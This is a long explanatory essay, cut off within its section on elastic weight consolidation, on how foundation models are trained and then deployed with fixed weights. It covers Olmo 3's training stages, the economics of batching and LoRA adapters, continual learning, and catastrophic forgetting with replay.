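# The train-then-deploy paradigm of foundation models: how long it may last and what could replace it

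## What does it mean to train a model first and deploy it afterwards?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data, such as text and images from the web, so that it can serve many purposes. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in August 2021. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models. In the train-then-deploy pattern, the developer trains the model in a long offline process, tests it, and then deploys it, meaning that people start to use it for real work. The model stops learning once it is deployed. Conversations with users don't change it, so a developer who wants it to know more or behave better has to train and release another version.

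### From data to user

Frontier companies publish little about their training runs, so the best view of the whole process comes from an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI and its partners built a family of language models, and gives the duration and hardware for each stage. The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion weights. A weight is a number, such as -0.180 or 0.191 (examples from Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*). The weights are random before training, and together they determine what the network computes from any input.

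Pretraining comes first. The team collected web pages, academic PDFs and code, and cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The lower the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the larger the error, or loss. Training software then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

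w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight and L is the loss. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Real training software refines this basic rule. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the learning rate peaked at 0.0006, and each update used about 8 million tokens. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 700,000 updates.

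Two shorter stages followed on the same principle. In midtraining, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and instructions. They then used another 100 billion tokens, many from long documents, to extend the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. The commercial model Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

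A pretrained network continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so post-training teaches it to answer. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the team first fine-tuned the model on example answers with the reasoning written out. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts (by checking a mathematical answer, for instance), and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. All three stages use the gradient step above with a different loss.

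For supervised fine-tuning, the team trained four candidates in parallel at different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights. The checkpoint that users download was therefore selected through a series of comparisons with other candidates. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the research behind the training recipe.

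Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company tested the model before release. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots during training, then based its final judgement on catastrophic risk on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier snapshots. Most of the published results come from the final snapshot, so they apply to that set of weights, and a different set would need its own tests. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is also tied to a specific version, with a field for the "versioned model name" that it covers.

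Opus 5's training data stop at its knowledge cutoff of May 2026, and its card is dated July 24. The model was therefore about two months out of date on its first day, and the gap has grown since. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku 5.5 arrived in October 2026. Anyone who used Haiku 4.5 until then had a model whose training data had ended about fifteen months earlier, although a search tool could fetch newer facts into its context.

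Running a trained model to produce output is inference. The software pushes the input through the network, produces a token, adds it to the input and repeats, and it leaves out the update step. (That omission is a choice about software, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an unreplicated experiment that blurs it.)

The last step is to replace the model. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Copies of Olmo 3 that people had already downloaded did not change. Users of a hosted model have less control because the company can withdraw the old version, as Anthropic announced it would with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

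### What a correction changes

Suppose a baker asks Claude to draft a flour order. The draft gives the amounts in pounds, and she replies that her supplier uses kilograms.

Her correction is now text in the context window. Each later reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the next draft should use kilograms, even though the model's weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The effect ends when she closes the conversation. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes the knowledge in a model's weights and the knowledge in its context as two forms of memory with no pathway between them.

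If her account has a memory feature, the product may also save a note that the supplier uses kilograms. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, describes such memory as a separate database that the model can refer to much like a web link or an attached file. Next week, the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, notes and instructions) can place the note in a new context window.

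The conversation has not changed the model's weights, so another baker with the same supplier who asks the same question an hour later may well get pounds again. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not affect its weights either, according to Transformer. Feedback can reach a later model slowly and indirectly. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists user feedback, bug reports and data that users have permitted for training among the material that may have been used to train Claude Sonnet 5.5. The first baker's remark could therefore become a tiny part of a later model's training data, though nobody knows how it would affect that model's answers about flour orders.

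### How the stages accumulated

Until the late 2010s, developers usually trained a neural network for a single task, using examples labelled for that task. A translation system and a spam filter used similar methods but had little else in common. Pretraining let developers train a model once on a very large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it for each task on a much smaller labelled set.

Prompting removed much of the work needed for each task. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from text in its input, without fine-tuning. Developers then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which brought models trained this way to a wide audience.

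Reinforcement learning for reasoning came next. OLMo 2's training, in 2024, already ended with a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, and Olmo 3 extended the approach to code and general chat. Developers now also train models to use tools, where a model runs a program, reads the output and decides what to do next. Preparation for tool use has begun to move earlier in training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests a midtraining stage designed for it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the model with this stage started about two points ahead of the one without it and kept that lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The experiment used one random seed and few steps, so it shows only that the lead lasts through the start of reinforcement learning, not that midtraining lets reinforcement learning achieve more.

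None of these additions replaced pretraining. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports on leading image-generation systems, published between April 2025 and April 2026, and finds the same four stages in all of them: pretraining, continued training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained in much the same order, with a public checkpoint from each major stage.

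Developers differ in the later stages of training. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 goes through preference optimization before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning first, then preference optimization and a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3, RL-Zero, skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. But that base model had already been pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens, so even the simplest of these recipes includes the expensive pretraining stage.

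Closed models are harder to check. Anthropic gives only a couple of sentences on how it trained Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which it released in September and October 2026. In each case, pretraining came first, followed by substantial post-training.

### Three features that can end separately

"Train-then-deploy" bundles together three things that need not go together.

1. Fixed weights: the weights do not change between releases.
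2. A shared copy: one set of weights serves all users.
3. Offline knowledge: the model acquires most of what it knows in an offline run before release.

Different products can use the same shared copy. Claude Fable 5 is open to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but they have the same weights and different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. But some customers already add their own weights to the shared copy. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models with LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of it. Two companies can then use the same Gemini model with different adapters.

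The additional 21 days of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 used roughly a ninth as many GPU-days as training the Olmo 3 base model. Even this additional training took place before Olmo 3.1 was released.

One feature of the pattern could disappear while the others remain. A company could train a private adapter for each customer and leave it unchanged for a year, so the weights would stay fixed but customers would no longer share one copy. Or it could update a single model every hour from everyone's use. All users would still share the weights, though these would hardly be fixed in any useful sense. A forecast that the pattern will end by some year is therefore not very informative unless the forecaster specifies which feature will disappear.

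Four alternatives compete with the present arrangement, and they differ in how much of it they would end.

| Alternative | Where the new learning goes | Feature it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and context around a fixed model | Text in the context window or in a database | None; the model gains information after release, but outside its weights |
| Very frequent releases | A new shared checkpoint every few hours or weeks | None outright; the weights stay fixed for shorter periods |
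| Weights that change during use | Some or all of the weights, during inference | Fixed weights, and also the shared copy if each user's changes stay separate |
| Learning mainly from experience | The weights, through trial and feedback | Offline knowledge, if most of the experience comes after release |

The condition in the last row matters. Replacing most of the pretraining text with practice in simulated tasks would be a large technical change, but if the practice ended before release, the model would still gain its knowledge offline, as it does now.

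### Continual learning, retraining and online learning

Discussions of what comes next often use the phrase "continual learning", but people mean different things by it. In the research field's sense, described in *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a model must learn from a stream of data whose character changes over time while keeping its earlier abilities, typically without free access to the old data. Keeping those abilities is the difficult part because of catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old skills when a network trains on new data.

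Scheduled retraining avoids much of this problem by keeping the old data. The developer mixes in newer material, trains offline, and releases a new checkpoint once it passes its tests. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* cites work in which continued pretraining, with a small fraction of the earlier data mixed back in, matched full retraining in models of up to 10 billion weights. Transformer therefore overstates the case when it writes that an update means retraining the model on everything it had already learned plus the new material. Continued pretraining takes less compute, but it is still a batch job, and users get the updated model only at the next release.

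In online learning, a model's weights change after each observation. A spam filter that updates every time its owner marks a message is learning online. If it starts missing last year's spam tricks again, it has still learned online, but it has failed at continual learning. A model that trained every night on the day's records and lost nothing it had learned before would be a continual learner but not an online one.

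*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes the quick succession of frontier models as "release cadence, not continual learning", and adds that nobody yet deploys true online weight updates from user data at scale. This seems right about the mechanism, but the distinction may matter less to users, since frequent releases, such as those of the code-editor company Cursor, shorten their wait for the results of new training.

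People also use the phrase for notes because many define it by the result, a system that improves with experience, and care little about where the improvement is stored. *When Memories Get Good* applies it, in quotation marks, to the notes that a model writes for its own later sessions, and expects these to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Thomson* (2026) uses it for further training of open-weight models so that institutions can build their own competitive systems, which is much closer to scheduled retraining. Transformer uses "learning" only for changes to the weights, so its definition excludes notes.

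I don't think either usage is wrong, but a claim that a product "learns continually" means little unless it specifies where the learning is stored. A note about kilograms helps one baker, who can ask for its deletion, while a change to the shared weights would reach every user and couldn't be removed by deleting a single line.

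## What does serving one fixed model save, and what does it give up?

A fixed model answers every user with the same weights, which makes each answer much cheaper than it would be if every user had a separate model. This gives developers a strong economic reason to keep the weights shared, but they give up whatever the model could have learned from its users.

### One read of the weights, many users

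To produce a token, a GPU combines the text so far with nearly all of the model's weights. A large model doesn't fit in the chip's fast memory, so the GPU has to fetch the weights from its main memory again for every token. If only one user is waiting, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights rather than calculating. Serving software therefore groups many conversations into a batch, so that the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

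Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, give the numbers for a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. It runs on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU that reads 3.35 terabytes a second:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

A single user can therefore get at most about 48 tokens a second. With 64 users in the batch, the same read yields 64 tokens, one for each user, so the GPU produces about 3,000 tokens a second and each user still gets 48. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, batching cuts the cost of a million tokens from about $11.60 to 18 cents.

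Measurements on real hardware show similar gains. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that raising the batch from 1 to 32 conversations increased the time per token only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens. For longer texts, the time doubled from 17 to 34 milliseconds, so the GPU produced only 16 times as many.

Longer texts gain less because users can't share everything. The GPU stores intermediate results for each token of a conversation, in what engineers call the KV cache, and rereads them whenever it produces a new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, batching does nothing to reduce this part of the reading. Ali and colleagues give a lower bound on the time per token that includes both the cache and the arithmetic. For a batch of B conversations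 it becomes:

time ≥ max[(W + C) / M, 2NB / F]

W is the size of the weights in bytes, C is the total size of the caches in the batch, and M is the memory speed. N is the number of weights, and F is the number of arithmetic operations the GPU can do per second, roughly 10¹⁵ for the H100 by their figures. For 64 users, the arithmetic takes about 9 milliseconds, and the GPU can do it while the weights are being read. At about 150 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and adding more users only makes everyone wait longer.

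The caches can become a problem well before that. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model of this size, needs about 160 kilobytes of cache per token. If each of the 64 users has 8,000 tokens of context, the caches add up to 82 GB, more than the weights. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the operator would need two, and each GPU would produce about 1,400 tokens a second instead of 3,000.

The example also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces the reading needed for one user's token, but different users' tokens use different weights, so a batch may still read most of the model. Such a model therefore needs a larger batch to get the same benefit from sharing. Memory speed also isn't always the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) finds that when models of 7 to 8 billion weights serve one user on an H100, the delay comes mainly from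 launching the many small programs that make up each step. The 48 tokens a second is therefore an upper limit that a real system may not reach.

If each of the 64 users has a separate set of weights because each model has learned different things, the hardware has to read 4,480 GB instead of 70 to give every user one token. One GPU's worth of memory speed again yields 48 tokens a second in total, and the operator needs 64 H100s just to hold the models. Chen and colleagues state that batching works only when the requests are for exactly the same model.

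The extra cost of private weights depends on how busy each model is. A hospital whose staff keep 64 conversations going at once can fill its own batch, so private weights would add little to its cost per token. An individual can't fill a batch, and would pay much more per token even for a smaller model. A private model with 7 billion weights could produce at most about 480 tokens a second for one user, at $1.16 per million tokens, which is more than six times the cost of the shared model ten times its size.

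Sharing one model still makes sense on newer hardware, but mainly because memory is limited rather than because reading the weights is slow. Ali and colleagues argue that agents make speed for a single user more valuable, because they carry out long tasks in which each step has to wait for the one before. Some chips therefore keep the weights in very fast on-chip memory. Nvidia's Groq 3 reads at about 150 terabytes a second, but each chip holds only half a gigabyte, so the 70 GB model would need at least 140 of them. Reading the weights would no longer be the bottleneck, but each customer's private copy would occupy more than half of a 256-chip rack.

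### Why learning costs more than answering

Answering requires only a forward pass through the network, while learning also requires a backward pass to compute the gradients. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass. For the 70-billion-weight model, this is roughly 420 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion.

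Memory grows by a larger factor. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, adds up what a common training set-up has to store for a model of this size:

| Stored during training | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights, at two bytes each | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weights | 280 GB |
| Gradients | 140 GB |
| Two running averages per weight, which the Adam optimizer uses to set the size of each change | 560 GB |
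| Total | 1,120 GB |

The total is 16 bytes per weight, the figure *ZeRO* (2019) derived, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. One H100 is enough to hold the model for answering requests, but training it takes at least 14. When Mehta spreads the work over eight devices in the layout that saves the most memory, each device must also exchange about 368 GB with the others for every update.

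Even so, the computation needed to learn from a conversation isn't prohibitive. Training can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, whereas a model generates its answer one token at a time. At the H100's peak speed, which real training doesn't reach, the computation to learn from 1,000 tokens would take about 0.4 seconds. Generating those tokens in a batch of 64 takes about 0.3 seconds of GPU time.

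Every update also has to read and rewrite the stored training state, however few examples it uses. Olmo 3 spread that work over about 8 million tokens per update. A model that updated after each conversation would spread it over perhaps a thousand, and the developer would then have a new set of weights to test. If the update applied to only one user, that user's requests could no longer be batched with anyone else's.

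It is therefore cheaper to collect records and train on many of them together. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cloud machine with eight A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) costs more than $30 an hour, while a terabyte of cloud storage costs less than $25 a month. At those prices, storing a very large number of conversations for a month costs less than one hour of training.

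### Adapters as a middle course

An adapter gives a customer some private weights without giving up the shared ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the adapted version of a weight matrix W as:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change W's output in only r independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only A and B.

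A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many. If the same ratio held for the whole 70-billion-weight model, the adapter would take up about 270 MB at one byte per weight. Chen and colleagues put the usual size at 0.1% to 1% of the model. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and got a 35 MB adapter for a 350 GB model. At that size, one copy of the model and a hundred adapters take about 354 GB of storage, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes.

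Adapters also reduce the memory and computation needed for training. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the frozen weights need no optimizer state. Computation falls less, because the backward pass still has to carry the error back through the frozen layers. It can skip the gradients for their weights, which leaves about two-thirds of the computation, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing published LoRA experiments.

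To serve many adapters together, the software splits the calculation. For an input x, it computes Wx for the whole batch using one copy of the shared weights, then adds BAx separately for each user. An operator could instead merge BA into W beforehand, which is faster if everyone uses the same adapter, but each merged version is then a full-sized model that can't share a batch with the others. The worked example shows how much of the saving survives:

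| Arrangement for 64 users | Weights to read for one token each | Tokens per second from one H100's memory speed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 70 GB | about 3,060 | $0.18 |
| Shared model, 64 private adapters | 87.5 GB | about 2,450 | $0.23 |
| 64 separate models | 4,480 GB | 48 | $11.60 |

These figures ignore caches and software overhead, but experiments with smaller models broadly support them. In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) kept the adapters in a server's ordinary memory and moved only those in use to the GPU. On one A100 with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, their system handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that kept five merged models handled 2.04 requests a second, and it ran out of memory with a hundred. The adapters in this test were very small, at rank 8, and the requests were synthetic. Tests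 with request patterns from a public chatbot site gave similar results, though with only about 26 adapters.

Punica uses the same split. Chen and colleagues report 12 times the throughput of existing serving systems when many adapters are in use, with about 2 milliseconds of added latency per token. Loading a new adapter onto the GPU also takes about 2 milliseconds. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public web application that served 25 adapted versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one A100. Private weights for each customer are therefore already affordable if the changes fit into an adapter.

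How much fits in an adapter depends on what the model has to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and tested it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With full training, the model solved 26.3% of the problems. The best adapter, at rank 256, reached 22.4% after 20 billion tokens, about what full training had achieved after 4 billion. But when they trained on a much smaller set of questions and answers about code, the rank-256 adapter matched full training, at about 50%. They also found that the changes full training makes to the weight matrices have 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which may explain the gap.

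Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports the same pattern over a wider range of ranks and dataset sizes. Adapters matched full training on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full training. The lab attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt at a problem, perhaps one bit if the reward only records whether the answer was right. At that rate, one experiment with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provided about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights.

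A baker's preference for kilograms, or even a company's style guide, should therefore fit easily in an adapter, but a new language or field of science may not. A higher rank helps, but less than it could. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) finds that standard training leaves much of a high-rank adapter's capacity unused.

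A single adapter is also poorly suited to learning a series of tasks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row, and low-rank adapters forgot the earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues found that adapters forget less, but they measured general abilities that the model had before the new training. The two results are compatible because freezing the base model protects the abilities it already had, but each new round of training can still overwrite what the adapter learned earlier.

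### Knowledge that stays inside a company

Much of what makes an experienced employee useful is knowledge that is in neither a model's training data nor its context, such as which supplier delivers late in December or why the company abandoned a product that seemed promising. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for continual learning on this difference between employees and models. The customer would gain most from a model that absorbed such knowledge, and a developer could charge for it.

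Customers already pay to train models for narrow tasks. By 2023, according to Sheng and colleagues, people had created hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) considers training a model for a task such as summarizing documents essentially solved, because a company can keep collecting examples and fine-tune again when the work changes. Training a model for a whole job is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything an employee will have to do, so nobody can write tests that cover it. An employee may also hear an instruction once and have to follow it for years.

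Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running many specialized models, predicts in its essay that such models will displace general ones. The essay gives arguments for this but no measurements. Its explanation of why a job is harder than a task deserves more trust, because it describes something Baseten's customers can't yet simply buy.

Confidentiality limits training on private data even within one company. A document system can check whether an employee is allowed to see a file before fetching it. An adapter trained on salary records and sales emails stores information from both in the same weights, and anyone who uses it might be able to extract either. The company could train a separate adapter for each department, but would lose some of the benefit of a model trained on data from the whole business.

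### Lessons pooled from many copies

If 10,000 copies of a model each work for an hour, together they do about as many hours of work as one person does in five years. If the model learned from all of that work, every copy could avoid a mistake that one copy had made the day before. Human organizations have nothing quite like this, because people have to teach each other.

As Mehta describes, developers already train large models by splitting the data across devices. Each device computes a gradient on its share, then all the devices average their gradients and make the same update. To match training on a single device, they must all hold the same weights at each step. Copies that had learned separately for a month would have different weights. Developers can merge models that have diverged, but Cho and colleagues note that such methods often adapt poorly to new tasks or require a stored model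 for each task.

Pooling therefore works most naturally if the copies stay identical and send their records to one central training run. Customers would still share one model, but its weights would change more often. Private learning instead favors different weights for each customer. A developer could put general lessons into the base and private ones into adapters, but an adapter is a correction to one particular W. When the developer changes the base, the old adapter may no longer fit, so someone has to test it again and perhaps retrain it.

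The developer and most users would gain from pooling lessons, but the customer who supplied a lesson may not. If a law firm's model works out a good negotiating tactic and the lesson enters the shared weights, the opposing firm gets it too. The customers with the most valuable lessons therefore have the strongest reason to withhold them. Permission to train on a user's data is easier to get from someone planning a holiday than from a bank. Ali and colleagues report that JPMorganChase selected SambaNova's hardware to run models on its own premises. Whatever the bank's reasons, a developer can't train on records that stay on the bank's own machines.

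A shared model that learns from its users can also learn the wrong things. Transformer points out that if a model updated every time a user gave feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its original training. A central training run gives the developer a chance to filter the records and test the result, but it delays updates.

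Some customers also don't want the model to change, for reasons separate from privacy law or certification. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, said that static weights help to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He worries that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. This is one executive's opinion, but a company that has built its invoicing around the exact form of a model's answers may lose more from an unexpected change than it gains from a slightly better model.

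### Lock-in and data from use

Customers would find it harder to leave a model that had learned their work. An adapter trained on that work stays with its base model, which usually belongs to the developer, so a customer who switched would have to start again with a model that hadn't been trained on its work. The developer could then charge more, or lose fewer customers when a rival released a better model.

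How strong this hold would be depends mostly on whether the customer keeps its own examples and tests. Suppose it has 100 million tokens of worked examples, about as many as in the math problems that Biderman and colleagues used. One pass over them with an adapter on the 70-billion-weight model would take about 23 GPU-hours at a third of the H100's peak speed, which costs less than $50 at $2 an hour. Even with several passes and some failed attempts, the computation would be a small part of the cost of switching. Preparing the examples and checking the new model's work would cost much more, so a customer can leave fairly easily only if it has kept its examples and tests and isn't relying on the developer's weights as the only record of its lessons.

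Buyers can anticipate lock-in through learned weights, and a careful one will ask for the records in the contract or choose a model whose weights it can download. For now, this lock-in is more a prediction based on switching costs than something anyone has measured. It would also create obligations for the developer, who would have to keep old base models running for customers whose adapters depended on them or help those customers move.

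Usage data could help a developer keep its customers and give it an advantage over its rivals. A product with more users collects more examples of what people want and where the model fails. If those examples improve the product, it attracts more users, who provide more examples. A new company can buy GPUs and download the public web, but it can't get another company's logs of user corrections that way.

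The size of the advantage depends on what the records contain. By Thinking Machines Lab's reasoning about rewards, a thumbs-up carries at most about one bit, so a million of them would hold less information than a rank-1 adapter could store. A detailed correction from an expert is far more useful, but experts often work for the clients who are least willing to share. More data also brings diminishing returns. Baseten argues that for a fixed task, one training run at the start is often enough if the company has plenty of data, so a rival with less data would lose little as long as it had enough. Fresh data matters more in fields where the work keeps changing, such as software, where new libraries and tools appear every week.

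None of this requires the weights to change while people are using the model. A developer can collect the records, remove what customers haven't agreed to share, train offline and release a new shared checkpoint. This keeps the savings from batching many users' requests together, but longer gaps between releases give rivals more time to catch up.

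## Why does further training damage what a model already knows?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. It happens because the same weights in a network contribute to many different answers, so changing them to correct one answer can make others worse.

### How one lesson overwrites another

Take a model with only two weights, b and c, which predicts how much flour a bakery uses in a day:

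flour in kg = b × trays of bread + c × trays of cake

On Monday the bakery makes one tray of bread and one of cake and uses 4 kg. The model learns b = 2 and c = 2, which fits. On Tuesday the bakery makes only one tray of bread and uses 3 kg. The model predicts 2 kg, so its squared error is 1. The gradient is −2 for b and zero for c, because the bakery made no cake that day. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step raises b to 2.5. Tuesday's squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, but Monday's rises from 0 to 0.25. If training continues on Tuesday alone, b approaches 3 and the model's prediction for Monday approaches 5 kg.

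The two weights b = 3 and c = 1 are enough to get both days right. Training on both days together finds these values, but training on Tuesday's data alone can't, because it leaves c unchanged.

The same thing happens with billions of weights. If training changes the weights w by a small amount Δ, the loss on the old data becomes roughly:

L_old(w + Δ) ≈ L_old(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss, and H is a matrix that describes the loss's curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights change, individually or together. In a well-trained model, g is close to zero on the old data, so most of the damage comes from the last term. Some changes do no harm. For example, if b rises and c falls by the same amount, the prediction for Monday stays at 4 kg.

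The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one, then on 17 that involved adding two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse at first, even though those sums were in both sets. In a second experiment, they compared a network with people who had learned two lists of word pairs in turn. After comparable practice on the second list, people remembered about half of the first, while the network remembered almost none of it. Adding units, changing the learning rate and freezing some connections didn't reduce the forgetting enough, although the network easily learned both lists when trained on them together. Roger Ratcliff found similar forgetting in models of recognition memory in 1990.

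A network's training examples share the same weights, which lets it answer questions it wasn't trained on but also causes interference. A lookup table avoids interference because adding an entry doesn't change the others, but it can't answer a question that isn't in the table. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (acquiring new ones), and a model with fixed weights has perfect stability but no plasticity.

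### Mixing old data back in

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old data in with the new. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of replay for pretraining in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset, then continued with either 300 billion tokens of another English dataset or 200 billion tokens of German web text. They kept the total amount of training the same, so each replayed token took the place of a new one.

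For a model with 405 million weights, the loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the second stage. After the German training it looked like this:

| Second stage | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| German only | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| German with 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| German with 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| German with 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 |
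| Retraining from scratch on both datasets | 2.26 | 1.25 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A rise from 2.17 to 3.56 means this probability fell by about three quarters on a typical token. With 25% replay, it fell by only about 15%, and the model learned German almost as well as without replay.

The switch between English datasets did less damage, so 5% replay was enough. Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 in the small model and by 0.23 in a model with 10 billion weights. With 5% replay, it rose by 0.06 and 0.04. At both sizes, the average loss over the two datasets was then within 0.02 of the loss from full retraining.

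Averages can hide losses on individual tests, though. The 10-billion-weight model averaged 47.7 across a set of benchmarks, close to the retrained model's 48.0, but it scored 28.8% on MMLU, against the retrained model's 37.8%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that their limited training data caused the gap, and pointed to a later project that used their methods and improved its MMLU score.

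Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and a model that continues at the low rate adapts poorly to new data. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised the rate again and lowered it gradually over the second stage. Raising the rate causes some of what looks like forgetting, even without new data. When they raised it but kept training on the Pile, the loss on the Pile still rose by 0.1 for a time, compared with 0.35 when they switched to the other English dataset. A developer can avoid raising the rate by holding it constant from one dataset to the next and lowering it only on a copy meant for release.

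Replay adds little computation. For the 70-billion-weight model in the previous section, an update on 300 billion tokens would cost about $210,000 at a third of the H100's peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour, and a 5% replay share would account for about $10,500 of that. The savings over full retraining also grow with each update. A developer that collects ten equal batches of data one after another would train on 55 batches in total if it retrained on everything each time, but only ten if it continued from the last checkpoint.

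Access to the old data is a bigger difficulty. A company that downloads an open-weight model often doesn't have its training data, and a developer may have to delete data for privacy reasons. Researchers have tried replacing the missing data with examples the model writes itself, but these can cover only what the model still knows. Anyone who does have the data must still decide how much pretraining text, how many example answers and how many reinforcement-learning problems to replay, because modern models go through several stages of training.

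It is also unclear how well a small replay share works over many updates. By the tenth batch, a 5% share spread evenly over the nine old ones gives each about 0.6%. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier experiment on restarting the learning rate, warns that replay may not be efficient enough over a long sequence of training stages. A larger share would take more compute. Replaying one old example for every new one doubles the compute needed for training, according to Hickok's *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025). Hickok used less replay while the model learned each task, then added a short phase of replay alone, and needed up to 55% fewer old examples for the same performance. He tested this on an image classifier, so the saving for language models could be quite different.

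### Penalties and separate modules

If the old data are gone, a developer can try to protect the weights that mattered most for them. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the new loss:

L = L_new + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Ωᵢ measures how important weight i was to the earlier tasks, wᵢ,old is the weight's value before the new training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated Ωᵢ from the Fisher information, which for each weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers. The penalty simplifies the curvature term above by treating each weight separately.

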